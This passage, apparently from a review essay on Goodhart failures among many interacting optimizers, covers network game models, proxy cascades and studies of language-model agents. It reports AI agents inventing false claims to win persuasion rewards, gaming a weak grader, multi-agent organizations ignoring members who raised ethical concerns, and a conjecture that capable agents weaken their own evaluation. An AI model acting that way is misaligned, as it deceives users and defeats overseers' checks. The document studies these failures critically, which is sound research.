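½*u*<sub>i</sub>² − *u*<sub>i</sub>(*ε*<sub>i</sub> + Σ<sub>j</sub> *P*<sub>ij</sub>*u*<sub>j</sub>)

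A negative cost is a gain. The external shock *ε*<sub>i</sub> is the return the agent gets from outside the network for each unit of action, and the link weight *P*<sub>ij</sub> is how much agent *j*'s action adds to that return. The agent does best by choosing exactly its total return, *ε*<sub>i</sub> + Σ<sub>j</sub> *P*<sub>ij</sub>*u*<sub>j</sub>. When all agents do this, their actions satisfy *u* = *ε* + *Pu*, so the equilibrium is

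*u* = (*I* − *P*)<sup>−1</sup>*ε*

Here *u* and *ε* list the actions and shocks of all agents, *P* is the matrix of link weights, and *I* is the identity matrix. If the links are weak enough, the inverse (*I* − *P*)⁻¹ equals *I* + *P* + *P*² + *P*³ + ⋯. The first term gives the direct effect of a shock, and each later term *Pᵏ* gives its effect after *k* links.

A ring is a simple example. Each agent responds to one neighbour with link weight *w*, and all agents receive a shock of 1. Each then acts at a level of 1 + *w* + *w*² + ..., which adds up to

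1/(1 − *w*)

This is 2 when *w* is 0.5 and 10 when *w* is 0.9. It rises sharply with the strength of the links and does not depend on the number of agents in the ring.

Suppose the agents disagree about the shocks or the links, and each assumes that the others share its model. Each agent works out the equilibrium under its own model and plays its part in it. The game-to-real gap is the agent's realized cost minus the cost it expected. Ferguson and colleagues prove that limiting the disagreement does not limit the gap. For any positive level of disagreement and any size of gap, they can construct a game with a larger gap.

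For disagreement about shocks, they use a ring of three agents. Each believes that its own shock is slightly below 1 and that the other two are exactly 1. If the difference is 1%, their formula gives these results for each agent:

| Link weight | Expected gain | Gap | Gap as a share of expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 0.009 | 0.43% |
| 0.9 | 49.6 | 0.063 | 0.13% |
| 0.99 | 4,966 | 0.66 | 0.01% |

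The theorem is correct that the gap grows without limit in absolute terms as *w* approaches 1, but the agents' gains grow even faster, so the mistake becomes less important to them.

In the example where the agents disagree about links, each of the three puts a slightly lower weight on a different link of the ring. Only one of them has a gap, which is about 4% of the expected gain if the weights differ by 0.01. The gap becomes arbitrarily large only if the shocks do.

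Strong links still make predictions more fragile. Ferguson and colleagues derive an upper limit on the gap, and for a ring this limit rises 45-fold as *w* goes from 0.5 to 0.9. In their simulations of random networks, larger disagreements led to larger differences between expected and realized costs, but in both directions, so some agents did better than they had expected.

### Whose errors matter

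Ferguson and colleagues show that an agent with a limited budget for gathering information can be wrong to look first at the most central agents in the network. Standard centrality measures rate an agent by adding up its effects along all paths to all other agents.

In an example with ten agents, agent 5 has the highest centrality, at 5.00, and agent 3 has a centrality of 3.75. Agent 4 mistakes one other agent's shock for 2 when it is 1. Agent 4's gap is 3.11 if the mistake is about agent 5 and 3.78 if it is about agent 3.

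When only one agent is mistaken, its gap equals its planned action multiplied by the extra return it wrongly expects from its neighbours. The reported gaps imply that an extra shock of 1 to agent 3 would add about 0.69 to agent 4's return, while the same shock to agent 5 would add about 0.58. Agent 5 is more central than agent 3 because of its connections to the rest of the network, but those connections matter less to agent 4. Ferguson and colleagues therefore propose measures calculated for pairs of agents instead.

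### Adding a goal to the network

The game-to-real gap compares a prediction with an outcome, not a proxy with a goal. Each agent wants exactly what its cost function measures. The gap can therefore be zero while the agents harm the people who set up the system, or large while they serve those people well. To make this a Goodhart model, we have to add a goal that depends on the agents' actions but is not part of their costs.

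Suppose ten teams form a ring, and *u*<sub>i</sub> is the number of hours a week that team *i* moves from useful work to improving its score on a metric. The goal loses one unit for each hour moved, so distortion is the total hours moved. Each team has a direct reward of 1, in place of the external shock. The link weight *w* measures how much more a team gains from gaming the metric when its neighbour does the same, perhaps because it can copy the neighbour's tricks. If *w* is negative, the team gains less.

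If a single manager controlled all ten teams and maximized the sum of their payoffs, each team's hours would be 1/(1 − 2*w*) instead of 1/(1 − *w*).

| Link weight | Hours lost with ten separate teams | Hours lost with one manager |
|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 8.0 | 6.7 |
| 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 0.25 | 13.3 | 20.0 |
| 0.4 | 16.7 | 50.0 |
| 0.5 or more | 20.0 or more | no limit |

When links are positive, meaning that optimizers help one another pursue the proxy, the strong optimizer does more damage than the ten weak ones. Each team ignores that its gaming makes gaming more rewarding for the next team, but the manager takes this into account and pushes the metric harder. When links are negative and optimizers hinder one another, as in the fishery, the weak optimizers do more damage.

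This depends on how the teams affect one another. If a neighbour's gaming also harmed a team, for instance because a boss compared their scores, each team would still choose the same hours, since it cannot control its neighbour. The manager would choose fewer, and could do less damage than the separate teams.

The same model can show how the use of a proxy spreads and, unlike the earlier simulations of copying, how that depends on who is linked to whom. Suppose only one team in the ring has a direct reward and *w* is 0.5. That team moves about 1 hour, the next about 0.5, the one after that about 0.25, and so on. The total is 2 hours, half of it from teams with no direct reward.

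If instead one leading team influences each of the other nine with a link weight of 0.5, and there are no other links, rewarding the leading team loses 5.5 hours in total, while rewarding one of the others loses only 1. When a goal depends on the total, the right centrality measure adds up a team's effects on everybody. That measure fails in Ferguson and colleagues' example because they ask how an error affects one particular agent.

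### Proxies in nested organizations

In a hierarchy, the proxy can change from one level to the next. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* gives the example of a company that wants profit and judges its sales department by revenue. The department judges its salespeople by the number of calls they make. Each level's proxy becomes the goal of the level below. Salespeople may then shorten their calls to make more of them, even if longer calls would sell more.

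Errors can build up along such a chain. Suppose each proxy has a correlation of 0.9 with the one above it, and the errors at different levels are normally distributed and unrelated. The number of calls has a correlation of only 0.81 with profit, and a third level of proxies would lower this to 0.73. If somebody chooses the option that scores highest on the third proxy out of 1,000, expected profit is about 2.4 standard deviations above average, compared with 2.9 if they use the first proxy.

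However, *Dead rats* argues that higher levels also limit failures at lower ones, an effect it calls the "proxy cascade". If short calls reduce revenue, the head of sales has a reason to stop them. If the sales department inflates its revenue with an accounting trick, the company's managers have a reason to intervene, because a company that loses too much money goes bankrupt. Market pressure at the top therefore passes down through every level.

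This is plausible for failures that reduce profit, but the top level protects only what it selects for. A sales method that misleads customers and raises profit would not be selected against. *Dead rats* uses the term "proxy appropriation" for cases in which a higher level benefits from a failure at a lower one, as when companies profit from addictive eating habits. In the laboratory simulation, selection at the top acted on publications, so it caused the decline in quality instead of preventing it.

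The cascade also has no formal model. The paper notes that existing models of proxy failure are field-specific and that it is unclear how they relate. Without a model, we cannot tell how much failure could persist under a given level of competition, or how long the correction would take to reach the bottom of a hierarchy.

Two of the commentaries published with the paper raise problems that also affect the cascade, although neither criticizes it directly. Konrad Szocik discusses policies against sexism and racism, which often use the share of women or non-white people in positions of power as their proxy. Szocik argues that this share can rise without either problem lessening, and that responsibility is spread among governments, institutions and individuals with conflicting interests. This arrangement has no single top level whose survival depends on reaching the goal, so there may be nothing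 to start a cascade.

Tomer Ullman and Sophie Bridgers argue that the paper's framework leaves out deliberate misunderstanding. In their example, a landlord asks a tenant to do "some weeding", and the tenant pulls up three weeds and stops. The tenant understands what the landlord wants, so a more precise measure would not solve the problem, and each added rule may create another loophole. In a hierarchy, a manager in the middle could do the same with an instruction from above. The people below might then work honestly towards a goal that the manager had distorted.

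## Experiments with competing and cooperating language models

A formal model has to specify how agents respond to a proxy, whereas in experiments with language models, researchers choose the reward and observe what the agents do to earn it.

### Training on an audience's approval

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to win over a simulated audience. They used two open models with about 8 billion parameters each, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. The researchers instructed them to stay faithful to these sources. Each task had 1,024 sources for training and another 1,024 for testing.

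The model wrote two drafts for each source. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 audience members with different characters, and each member chose a draft. El and Zou compared two training methods. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce the draft that most of the audience chose. Text feedback does this too, and also trains the model to predict what each audience member thought of the drafts.

The proxy here is the audience's approval, and the goal is text that appeals to people without misleading or harming them. GPT-4o checked the test texts for several kinds of harm. Distortion is the rise in the share of texts that fail a check. With text feedback, the shares changed as follows:

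| Type of harm | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation (sales) | 0.91% | 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Populism (elections) | 26.69% | 29.87% | 23.02% | 24.97% |
| Disinformation (elections) | 5.70% | 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Disinformation (social media) | 1.66% | 4.79% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Unsafe encouragement (social media) | 1.60% | 1.86% | 0.98% | 1.37% |

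Nine of the ten shares rose, most by less than two percentage points. Qwen's social media disinformation rose by 189%, from about 17 to 49 posts in 1,024, while Llama's fell by 29%, from about 80 to 57. Relative changes can make small effects look large. For example, Qwen's 40% rise in misrepresentation is about four extra pitches in 1,024, which is about how much repeated runs of the same check differed.

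The labels are also broader than what the checks measure. A text counts as disinformation if it contains a number that is not in the source. This check flags a post that changed a death toll from "at least 78" to 80, but not false claims without numbers. The populism check looks for phrases such as "take back", which many readers would not consider harmful.

The gains in approval were modest. Models trained with text feedback beat their untrained versions in 50.5% to 57.5% of comparisons, depending on the model and task. El and Zou also showed pairs of Llama's sales pitches to real people, who preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), nearly the same rate as the simulated audience.

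This is good evidence that the persuasive gains carry over to people, at least for one model and one task. It does not show that false claims produced the gains, since training raised the share of pitches containing misrepresentation only from 2.3% to 2.6%, far too little to explain a six-point gain.

The harms also depended on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described only by age, sex, education, income and type of home area. Approval, populism and misrepresentation rose again, but on average election disinformation did not change and unsafe encouragement fell slightly.

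### Approval or rivalry

El and Zou describe their results as a race to the bottom caused by market competition, but both drafts came from the same model, and no rival was learning to beat it. In effect, the training repeatedly picks the better of two drafts by approval. By the formula for best-of-*n* selection, choosing between two drafts produces a divergence of only 0.19 nats per source. A monopolist that tested two versions of every advertisement on its customers would apply the same pressure.

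An experiment that separated approval from rivalry would need three versions of the training, with equal numbers of drafts and training steps:

- random selection, where the model trains on either draft regardless of what the audience thinks;
- approval alone, where the audience rates each draft by itself and the model trains on the one with the higher rating;
- rivalry, where two separate models address the same audience, and each trains on the drafts that beat the other's.

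Random selection is a necessary baseline because fine-tuning may change a model's behaviour by itself. Any harm under approval alone beyond that baseline would come from optimizing approval, and any further harm under rivalry would come from competition. With rejection fine-tuning, Qwen's rate of misrepresentation rose from 0.91% to 1.43%, although its win rate in sales hardly moved from 50%.

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained models to persuade with no rival present. The model plays the prosecutor in historical criminal trials and receives a fixed list of evidence. Another model plays a juror and reports its probability of convicting after each of three rounds. The reward is almost entirely the rise in that probability.

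With a sceptical juror who started at 10%, training increased Qwen3-8B's average effect from 37 percentage points to 86, close to the maximum of 90. Invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. Optimizing one listener's belief is therefore enough to cause this kind of harm. Rivalry could still add to it. The sizes of the two effects can't be compared, because Wei and colleagues used a different training method and measure.

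Some honest strategies, such as logical argument, were also associated with large shifts in the juror's belief. The reward does not distinguish between honest and dishonest persuasion. The trained models became worse at recognizing their own false claims, so they need not have intended to deceive when they invented them.

*MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tests language models both alone and in competition. Ten models chose memes to post in a simulated online community and earned points for popularity. Working alone, they chose a harmful meme 43% of the time on average. In a tournament where they could see one another's scores, the average was 46%, with six models choosing harmful memes more often and four less often. When they worked alone again but faced elimination if they missed a high target, the average was 58%.

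The threat of elimination therefore did more harm than the presence of rivals, although the tournament also penalized agents for posting in the same place, which confounds the comparison. Harmful memes earned fewer points on average because moderators removed some of them. An agent that chose them was misjudging the proxy, which makes this a weak example of a Goodhart failure.

Competition also affects some models much more than others. In *Toolflation* (2026), seller agents compete to get buyer agents to choose their software tools. Unsupported claims in the tool descriptions multiplied when one model acted as the seller but stayed near their original level with four others. Dishonesty also does not always help an agent win. *Evolving Deception* (2026) reports that in bidding contests, explicit permission to deceive made agents deceive more but did not improve their win rates.

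### One agent or a whole organization

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies cooperation instead. It compares a single agent with an organization of agents in different roles, all running on the same model, on the same 12 tasks. One task is to build a news recommendation system that maximizes views, using data in which false stories attract more views. Other tasks are to write business proposals, which a grader scores from 0 to 1 for business value and, separately, for ethics.

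With Claude Opus 4.1, organizations' proposals scored 0.55 higher on business value and 0.48 lower on ethics than those of single agents. Part of the gap arose because single agents refused more tasks, but 78% of it remained when Shen and colleagues excluded refusals. Human raters also considered the organizations' proposals less ethical.

The transcripts suggest two reasons. First, managers split the job into parts, and ethical concerns left out of a part's description tended to disappear. Each part then worked like a proxy that omits something the principal values. Second, agents who did raise concerns had little influence, because others ignored their emails and later stopped writing to them.

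With Claude Opus 4.5, a newer model, the ethics gap almost disappeared on the business proposals, falling to 0.05, but stayed at 0.14 on news recommendations. Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap for two GPT models. They also tested 90 organizations of 3 to 16 agents and found that the organizations' structure made little difference.

The experiment holds the model fixed but not the total optimization pressure, so an organization may do worse partly because it searches harder. Several 2026 studies do give teams and single agents equal budgets, but they measure how well the agents solve problems instead of how much they distort a goal:

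- *At Equal Inference Cost* (2026) finds no clear difference between a team and a single agent with the same total number of model calls.
- *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) favours single agents when both may write the same amount of reasoning, and suggests that teams lose information when they pass messages.
- *PACE* (2026) examines why such comparisons disagree. In one set of results, debating agents led by about 8 percentage points when the budget was too small for either side to finish reasoning, but single agents led by 2 to 4 points with larger budgets.
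- *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) treats the choice between one stronger agent and many weaker ones mathematically. The answer depends on how quickly a single agent improves with more computation.

Given these results, the total number of calls or reasoning steps is a plausible unit of optimization pressure. Experiments comparing distortion would also need equal budgets, and would have to measure the proxy and the goal separately.

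*The Little Scientist* (2026) reports both measurements, though not with equal budgets. Its agents write programs that look for patterns in DNA, with a small test as the proxy and a larger benchmark as a better measure of the goal. The best program from a pool of single attempts scored 0.876 on the benchmark, and the best from agents that kept revising their work scored 0.877. But among 114 single attempts, the one with the highest proxy score was "pathological". Selecting once from many weak attempts was enough to produce a Goodhart failure, as in the earlier example of a funder who keeps only the best submission.

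### Dividing one reward among several agents

A team's behaviour may also depend on how its members share the reward. *Strong Sub-Agents in a Monitored "Private" Channel Under a Weak RL Supervisor*, Park's 2026 student project for a Stanford course, tests this with three agents that solve programming problems together. Each is a separately trained version of an 8-billion-parameter model. A weaker 3-billion-parameter model reads their conversation and code and gives a score from 0 to 1, without seeing whether the code passes its tests. The score is a proxy for working code, so Park measures distortion as the average score minus the share of programs that pass.

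Park compares three rules for dividing the reward. Under the joint rule, every agent receives the team's score. Under separate grades, the supervisor scores each agent's contribution. Under marginal credit, the program replaces one agent's contribution with a new attempt by the same agent, and the agent's reward is the resulting drop in the team's score. If the score falls from 0.80 to 0.75, the agent receives 0.05.

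After 240 training steps, Park tested the agents on 50 new problems. These are averages over five training runs, with standard errors for the gap:

| Agents and rule | Supervisor's score | Share that passes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.16 ± 0.08 |
| Three, joint | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 ± 0.07 |
| Three, separate grades | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.25 ± 0.02 |
| Three, marginal credit | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.03 ± 0.05 |

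The rule made a large difference. The marginal-credit team had the lowest supervisor's score of the three but produced the most working programs. Park had expected separate grades to increase gaming because each agent would have its own proxy to exploit, but the team with separate grades did no worse than the team under the joint rule.

The effect of the number of agents is less certain. Three agents under the joint rule had a larger gap than one agent, but the difference of 0.09 is smaller than its standard error of about 0.11. The comparison also does not hold total pressure constant.

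The supervisor was easy to game because it gave failing programs generous scores, averaging 0.61 compared with 0.73 for programs that passed. It often praised the agents' teamwork when the code did not work.

Park argues that marginal credit helps because it rewards an agent for its real effect. This explanation is incomplete, because the effect is still measured by the flawed score, so an agent that made bad code look better would also earn credit. The supervisor's praise may reflect the conversation as a whole, which a single agent can hardly change. The project covers only one pair of models and one type of task, and marginal credit requires an extra evaluation for every agent.

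### Gaming in federated learning

In federated learning, several data holders train a model together without sharing their data. Each trains the current model on its own data and sends the resulting changes to a server, which combines them. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) treat this as a game in *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning*. The server cannot observe honest effort, so it bases rewards on test scores, which are the proxy *M*. The goal *W* is how well the shared model works for the population it should serve.

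Their manipulability index considers every change that one participant could make to its own behaviour and takes the largest value of

(gain in *M*) / (gain in *W* + *ε*)

The small positive number *ε* prevents division by zero. If *ε* is 0.1, honest work that raises both *M* and *W* by 5 gives about 1, while a trick that raises *M* by 5 and leaves *W* unchanged gives 50. With an *ε* of 0.01, the same trick gives 500, so the size of the index means little by itself. Because losses count as zero, the index also gives the same value to a harmless trick and to one that ruins the model.

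The Price of Gaming measures the actual damage:

(*W* with honest participants − *W* with gaming) / *W* with honest participants

If gaming lowers *W* from 80 to 60, the price is 0.25. The Price of Cooperation is the relative change in *W* when some participants start to cooperate. A positive Price of Cooperation is a benefit, despite the name.

The server can also penalize violations. A participant's payoff is then its benefit minus *α* times the expected number of detected violations, where *α* is the strength of the penalty. Suppose gaming brings a benefit of 10 and 0.5 expected detections, while honest work brings a benefit of 8 and 0.1 expected detections. The two payoffs are equal when *α* = 2/0.4 = 5, and gaming has the lower payoff when *α* is higher.

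Strong penalties can also discourage useful cooperation if it sometimes looks like a violation. If cooperation adds 3 to a participant's benefit and 0.2 to its expected violations, it is worthwhile until the penalty *α* reaches 15, so any penalty between 5 and 15 deters gaming but not cooperation. But if it adds 0.75 violations, it stops being worthwhile at 4, and no penalty deters gaming without also deterring cooperation. Kim and colleagues state that the threshold for gaming is never above the one for cooperation, but their assumptions do not rule out this second case, and their proof allows the range between the thresholds to be empty.

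Gaming and penalties can also drive participants away. In the mathematical model, the share who take part in the next round depends on the current share *x*, because a model with fewer contributors is less useful. Suppose the next share is 3*x*² − 2*x*³. If 60% take part, the share grows to 65% and then 72%, but if 40% take part, it shrinks to 35% and then 28%. The tipping point is 50%, and a small change in the rules could push a group across it. If a change in the current share always produces a smaller change in the next share, there is no tipping point.

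The manipulability index considers only one participant at a time, so it can miss failures like the one in Manheim's threshold model. A system below the hidden limit looks safe on the index even if all the agents together would cross that limit. In Kim and colleagues' simulations, participants follow fixed honest or gaming strategies, so the results can show how much harm gaming does but not whether real participants would start doing it.

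### Copies that fail together

In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026), a review for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson argues that misbehaviour can be highly correlated among copies of the same model. If something about a situation leads one copy to misbehave, other copies in that situation are likely to misbehave too. Their failures then occur together, as they do among searchers that share a metric.

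Anderson describes two ways this can happen. Agents can pass ideas to one another, or they can all encounter the same trigger in a shared environment, such as a common store of program code. It is unclear which of these explains the incidents, because agents that found messages from other misbehaving agents may already have been looking for ways to cheat. Limiting communication would do little to prevent misbehavior caused by a shared trigger.

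Anderson recommends monitoring agents with a different model, preferably from a different family. If an agent misbehaves in 1% of tasks, a monitor that independently misses one case in ten would let through misbehavior in 0.1% of tasks, while a monitor with exactly the same blind spots as the agent could miss all of it.

Selection can turn a varied population into near-copies. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), new agents inherited slightly altered instructions from existing ones. When the market favoured agents that used little text, the population moved towards short and inaccurate answers. In 8 of 10 runs with selection, every agent at the end descended from a single founder, compared with none of the 10 runs without selection.

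The number of agents can change which model spreads. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) studies a game in which players contribute to a shared target and risk a loss if the group misses it. When the whole population was one group, selection favoured the model that contributed least, because it did better than the others in the group, and groups then reached the target less often. From about seven or eight agents, selection favoured a different model when the risk was moderate or high, so adding agents does not always make selection more harmful. This change in the favoured model disappeared when selection was weak or when the researchers removed one of the candidate models.

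## Which simplifications drive the results

Most models of interacting optimizers share several simplifications, and some of their conclusions would change without them. The goal never changes in any of these six, for instance, and they have other features in common:

| Model | Do agents know the goal? | Does anyone revise the evaluation? | Can agents leave? | Source of the numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
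| Manheim's threshold | No | No | No | Illustration |
| Sourbut and colleagues' delegation games | No | No | No | Random payoffs |
| Smaldino and McElreath's laboratories | No | No | Only by removal | Illustration |
| Braganza's contest for rank | Yes | No | Only by removal | Partly from psychology |
| Liu and colleagues' authors and reviewers | No | Yes, the reviewers | No | Illustration |
| El and Zou's persuasive language models | Partly, from instructions | No | No | Real models, simulated audience |

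### A fixed goal that agents understand

Agents in Braganza's contest do not choose practices that serve only the proxy, because they value the goal and know how much their work contributes to it. In the simplified version of the model, agents who misjudge that contribution can produce less of the goal. Suppose the true goal angle is 90°, so work that serves only the proxy contributes nothing to the goal. With a talent of 10 and equal weight on goal and rank, agents who know the true angle choose a practice angle of 45° and each produce a goal value of 5.0. Agents who think the goal angle is 45° choose 22.5° and each produce only 3.5. They also work harder, because they overestimate how much their work contributes to the goal.

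Such a mistake could last a long time. In the earlier version of the model, Braganza points out that misdirected effort stays hidden as long as people judge the system mainly by the proxy.

People may also disagree about the goal. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* assumes a single user with one fixed utility function, who can represent many people only if they all want the same thing. The paper suggests studying users with different goals as a next step. If the goal changes over time while the proxy stays the same, the gap between them can grow even without extra optimization pressure. A population that adapts only through selection would probably adjust to such a change more slowly than a single optimizer that someone could instruct directly.

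### Metrics that feed into one another

The simulated laboratories and Braganza's agents each face a single metric, but real institutions often use one another's metrics. A university may judge researchers by the journals they publish in, and a funder may then judge them by both the journals and the university.

A second metric helps if its errors are independent of the first metric's errors. If two ratings each have an error variance of 1, their average has an error variance of 0.5. If the second rater bases half of its rating on the first, the error variance of the average is 0.625, and if it copies the first, it is 1. Adding linked metrics to the simulations could therefore reduce distortion or just repeat the same errors.

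Frey, Hedges and colleagues (2021), in *Composing games into complex institutions*, offer a method for linking games. An ordinary game has fixed players and returns payoffs only to them. An "open game" also has inputs and outputs of specified types, such as a player's name or a water level. Two open games can be connected when the output of one has the type that the other needs as an input. Modellers can combine them in several ways:

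- substitution puts a whole game into a slot in a larger one;
- sequential composition passes the result of one game to the next;
- parallel composition runs games side by side;
- branching lets the outcome of one game determine which game comes next.

Frey and colleagues base one example on irrigation systems in Nepal. Each field is an open game that takes in a farmer and a water level and outputs the remaining level. Three farmers in a row share 10 units of water. A farmer who opens the gate slightly takes 2 units, and one who floods the field takes up to 5. Without supervision, flooding is better for each farmer, so the first two use all the water. The example then adds a monitor who receives 20% of the farmers' water and takes another 70% from anyone who floods. A moderate farmer now keeps 1.6 units and a flooding farmer 0.5, so moderate use by everyone becomes an equilibrium. Adding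 the monitor doubles the number of outcomes in a standard payoff table from 8 to 16, but the version built from linked open games needs only two more boxes and their connections.

To represent interlocking metrics, the games would have to pass on scores instead of water. A journal game could output an acceptance, which a funding game would take as input. Each evaluator would have to be a player with its own proxy, and each game would need to record the true value of the work, hidden from the players, so that researchers could measure distortion. The games also run forward in time, so if a journal and a funder rely on each other, the modeller has to split the loop into rounds, with last year's grants affecting this year's journal decisions.

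Frey and colleagues do not model proxies. They state that their method adds no new equilibria and does not find existing ones faster, and a large system of linked games may have hundreds of equilibria. The method would make a model of interlocking metrics easier to build and modify, but not necessarily easier to solve.

### An evaluation that never changes

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, prove a result for one principal, one agent and a fixed evaluation. The quality of the agent's work has *N* dimensions, such as accuracy and clarity, but the evaluation covers only *K* of them. The agent divides a limited amount of effort among all *N*. The weight it gives to a dimension that the evaluation covers is

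*λr* + (1 − *λ*)*w*

and the weight it gives to any other dimension is (1 − *λ*)*w*. Here *w* is the dimension's importance to the principal, *r* is its weight in the evaluation, and *λ* is how strongly the evaluation drives the agent. If each dimension has diminishing returns to effort, the agent never puts more than the ideal effort into an uncovered dimension, and it puts in less whenever every dimension gets some effort. The principal always ends up with less than the best possible value.

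For example, suppose there are two dimensions with *w* = 1, the evaluation covers one of them with *r* = 1, and quality is the square root of effort. With 100 units of effort, the ideal split is 50 and 50. An agent with *λ* = 0.5 splits its effort 80 and 20, and the principal loses 5% of the possible value. With *λ* = 0.9 the split is 99 and 1, and the loss is 23%.

Wang and Huang also argue that distortion grows as agents get more tools. Because tools can interact in pairs, the number of quality dimensions grows roughly with the square of the number of tools. If evaluators cannot keep up, the share of dimensions they cover approaches zero. This decline in coverage follows from the assumptions, but greater distortion does not. In the example with *λ* = 0.5, the loss falls from 5% when the evaluation covers one of two dimensions to 0.5% when it covers one of 100, because the agent then spends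 nearly all its effort on dimensions that it values correctly relative to one another.

Everything above concerns an agent that takes the evaluation as given. Wang and Huang conjecture, without a full proof, that a sufficiently capable agent would weaken the evaluation itself, for instance by producing work that is harder to assess. They reason that extra effort on quality has diminishing returns, so beyond some level of capability the agent gains more by weakening the evaluation. This argument requires the net benefit of weakening the evaluation to keep rising with capability, which they have not shown in general. They also conjecture that just above this level, a more capable agent may leave the principal worse off.

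If the conjectures are true, they give a reason to divide work among weak agents. Two agents below the critical level would not interfere with the evaluation, but one agent with their combined resources might. However, many agents could overload a shared evaluator. The paper leaves models with several agents to future work.

Other researchers have let evaluators respond. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, trained a small language model to score well with a reward model, then retrained the reward model on judgments of the new answers, repeating this process for four rounds. A much larger reward model stood in for human judges and supplied the "true" score. In the first round, the true score fell below zero once training had moved the language model far from its starting point. After four rounds it stayed positive at that distance, at least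 when the language model restarted from its original version in each round. Improvements slowed after three rounds, though, and some overoptimization remained after four.

Keeping all earlier judgments and restarting the language model each time worked best. When training instead continued from an overoptimized model, the model often failed to recover. This may be a problem for institutions that revise a metric, because they cannot reset the habits people formed under the old one.

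With many evaluators, frequent revision can even backfire. In *Collective dynamics of strategic classification*, Couto, Barsotti and Santos (2025) model banks and loan applicants who keep adapting to one another. Banks set either a medium or a high threshold. Good applicants can repay a loan, but to pass the high threshold they must improve their records further, at a cost. Bad applicants can fake their records or, at a higher cost, actually improve. Banks with the medium threshold cannot detect fakes. In both populations, strategies spread when they do better than average.

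When 85% of applicants are good, there are two stable outcomes. In the first, all banks are strict and good applicants make unnecessary improvements. In the second, all banks are moderately strict and accept the fakers. When banks and applicants adapted at the same speed, 30% of starting points led to the second outcome, which the banks like least. When banks adapted five times as fast, 52% did. In a 2021 study by Zrnic and colleagues, by contrast, faster updating by a single decision-maker reduced the risk to both sides. Couto and colleagues suggest that having many banks may explain the difference.

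Whether the second outcome is worse depends on whose interests count. With the payoffs in this example, banks earn 9.5 per applicant when they are medium and 17 when they are strict, but the total for banks and applicants together is 59.4 when banks are medium and 55.1 when they are strict.

Better measurement helped more reliably than faster revision. In a version of the model where medium banks could detect fakes and half of applicants were good, 96% of starting points led to medium banks and honest improvement.

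### Agents who cannot leave

A laboratory in the simulations cannot move to an institution with a better metric. *Bonus Culture* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2016) shows that letting agents leave can favor institutions with bad metrics instead of putting pressure on them. Workers in its model have one task that employers can measure, such as sales, and one that employers can't, such as avoiding hidden risks. They do the second task only out of personal ethics. Workers know how skilled they are, but employers do not.

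A single employer gives less skilled workers too small a bonus, so that skilled workers have little to gain by posing as less skilled. Competing employers instead offer skilled workers too large a bonus, because a high bonus rate attracts people who expect to produce a lot. The skilled workers then neglect the unmeasured task.

Suppose a fifth of workers are skilled and produce one extra unit. A unit of measured output is worth 3 to the employer, and a unit of effort on the other task is worth 2. Efforts *a* and *b* on the two tasks cost the worker *a*²/2 + *b*²/2 + *ab*/2. The best bonus for every worker is 2 per unit of output. A single employer sets a bonus of 1.81 for the less skilled workers, while competing employers set a bonus of 2.69 for the skilled ones. The average welfare loss per worker is 0.019 with a single employer and 0.063 with competing employers.

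Welfare is highest at some level of competition between a single employer and perfect competition. The harm from competition depends on workers differing in skill. If they differ in ethics instead, competition is neutral or beneficial.

Competition looks better when the principals, rather than the agents, can leave. In simulations for *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, a user tries up to six misaligned AIs and keeps the most useful one. Adding a second AI usually makes the user considerably better off. These users choose by their own goal and can correctly judge how well each AI serves it, whereas the workers in Bénabou and Tirole's model choose employers by pay.

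### No common unit of pressure

Results are hard to compare across models because the models measure optimization pressure in different ways. The fishery model counts boats, the laboratory simulation copies successful laboratories, and Braganza varies the share of losers. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* uses an abstract parameter that has no agreed conversion into any of these. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* lists the budgets of ten AI research systems in units that include GPU-hours, dollars, tokens and simulation runs. A finding that many weak optimizers match a strong one therefore holds only for the unit used in that model, and another unit could reverse it.

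For searches, the *Vocabulary* paper proposes counting every candidate the evaluator scores, across all agents and generations. Each candidate is another chance for a misleadingly high score, so spreading a search over more generations does not make it safer. This count seems a good unit for searchers, but it does not apply to fishers choosing how many boats to send out.

Holding budgets equal also does not show why a score improved. *At Equal Inference Cost* warns that a rising score may come from gaming the metric or from agents learning to agree with one another, so it reports performance on tasks not used for selection.

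### Convenient numbers and simulated people

Few of these models use numbers fitted to data, and their results can depend on the numbers chosen. In Couto and colleagues' model, doubling a bank's gain from a good loan raises the share of starting points that lead to medium banks and fakers from 15% to 30%. The finding that two stable outcomes exist is therefore more reliable than the odds of reaching either.

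Researchers can also test a model without fitting it. *A simple model suggesting economically rational sample-size choice drives irreproducibility* (2019) recommends "pattern predictions", which follow from a specific flaw in a proxy. For instance, if journals favour positive results, published studies should tend to overstate the size of effects. Researchers can check this against data and rival models. A pattern is weaker evidence if several mechanisms could produce it. Longer publication lists are consistent with a decline in care, but also with Leibel's finding that papers have more co-authors.

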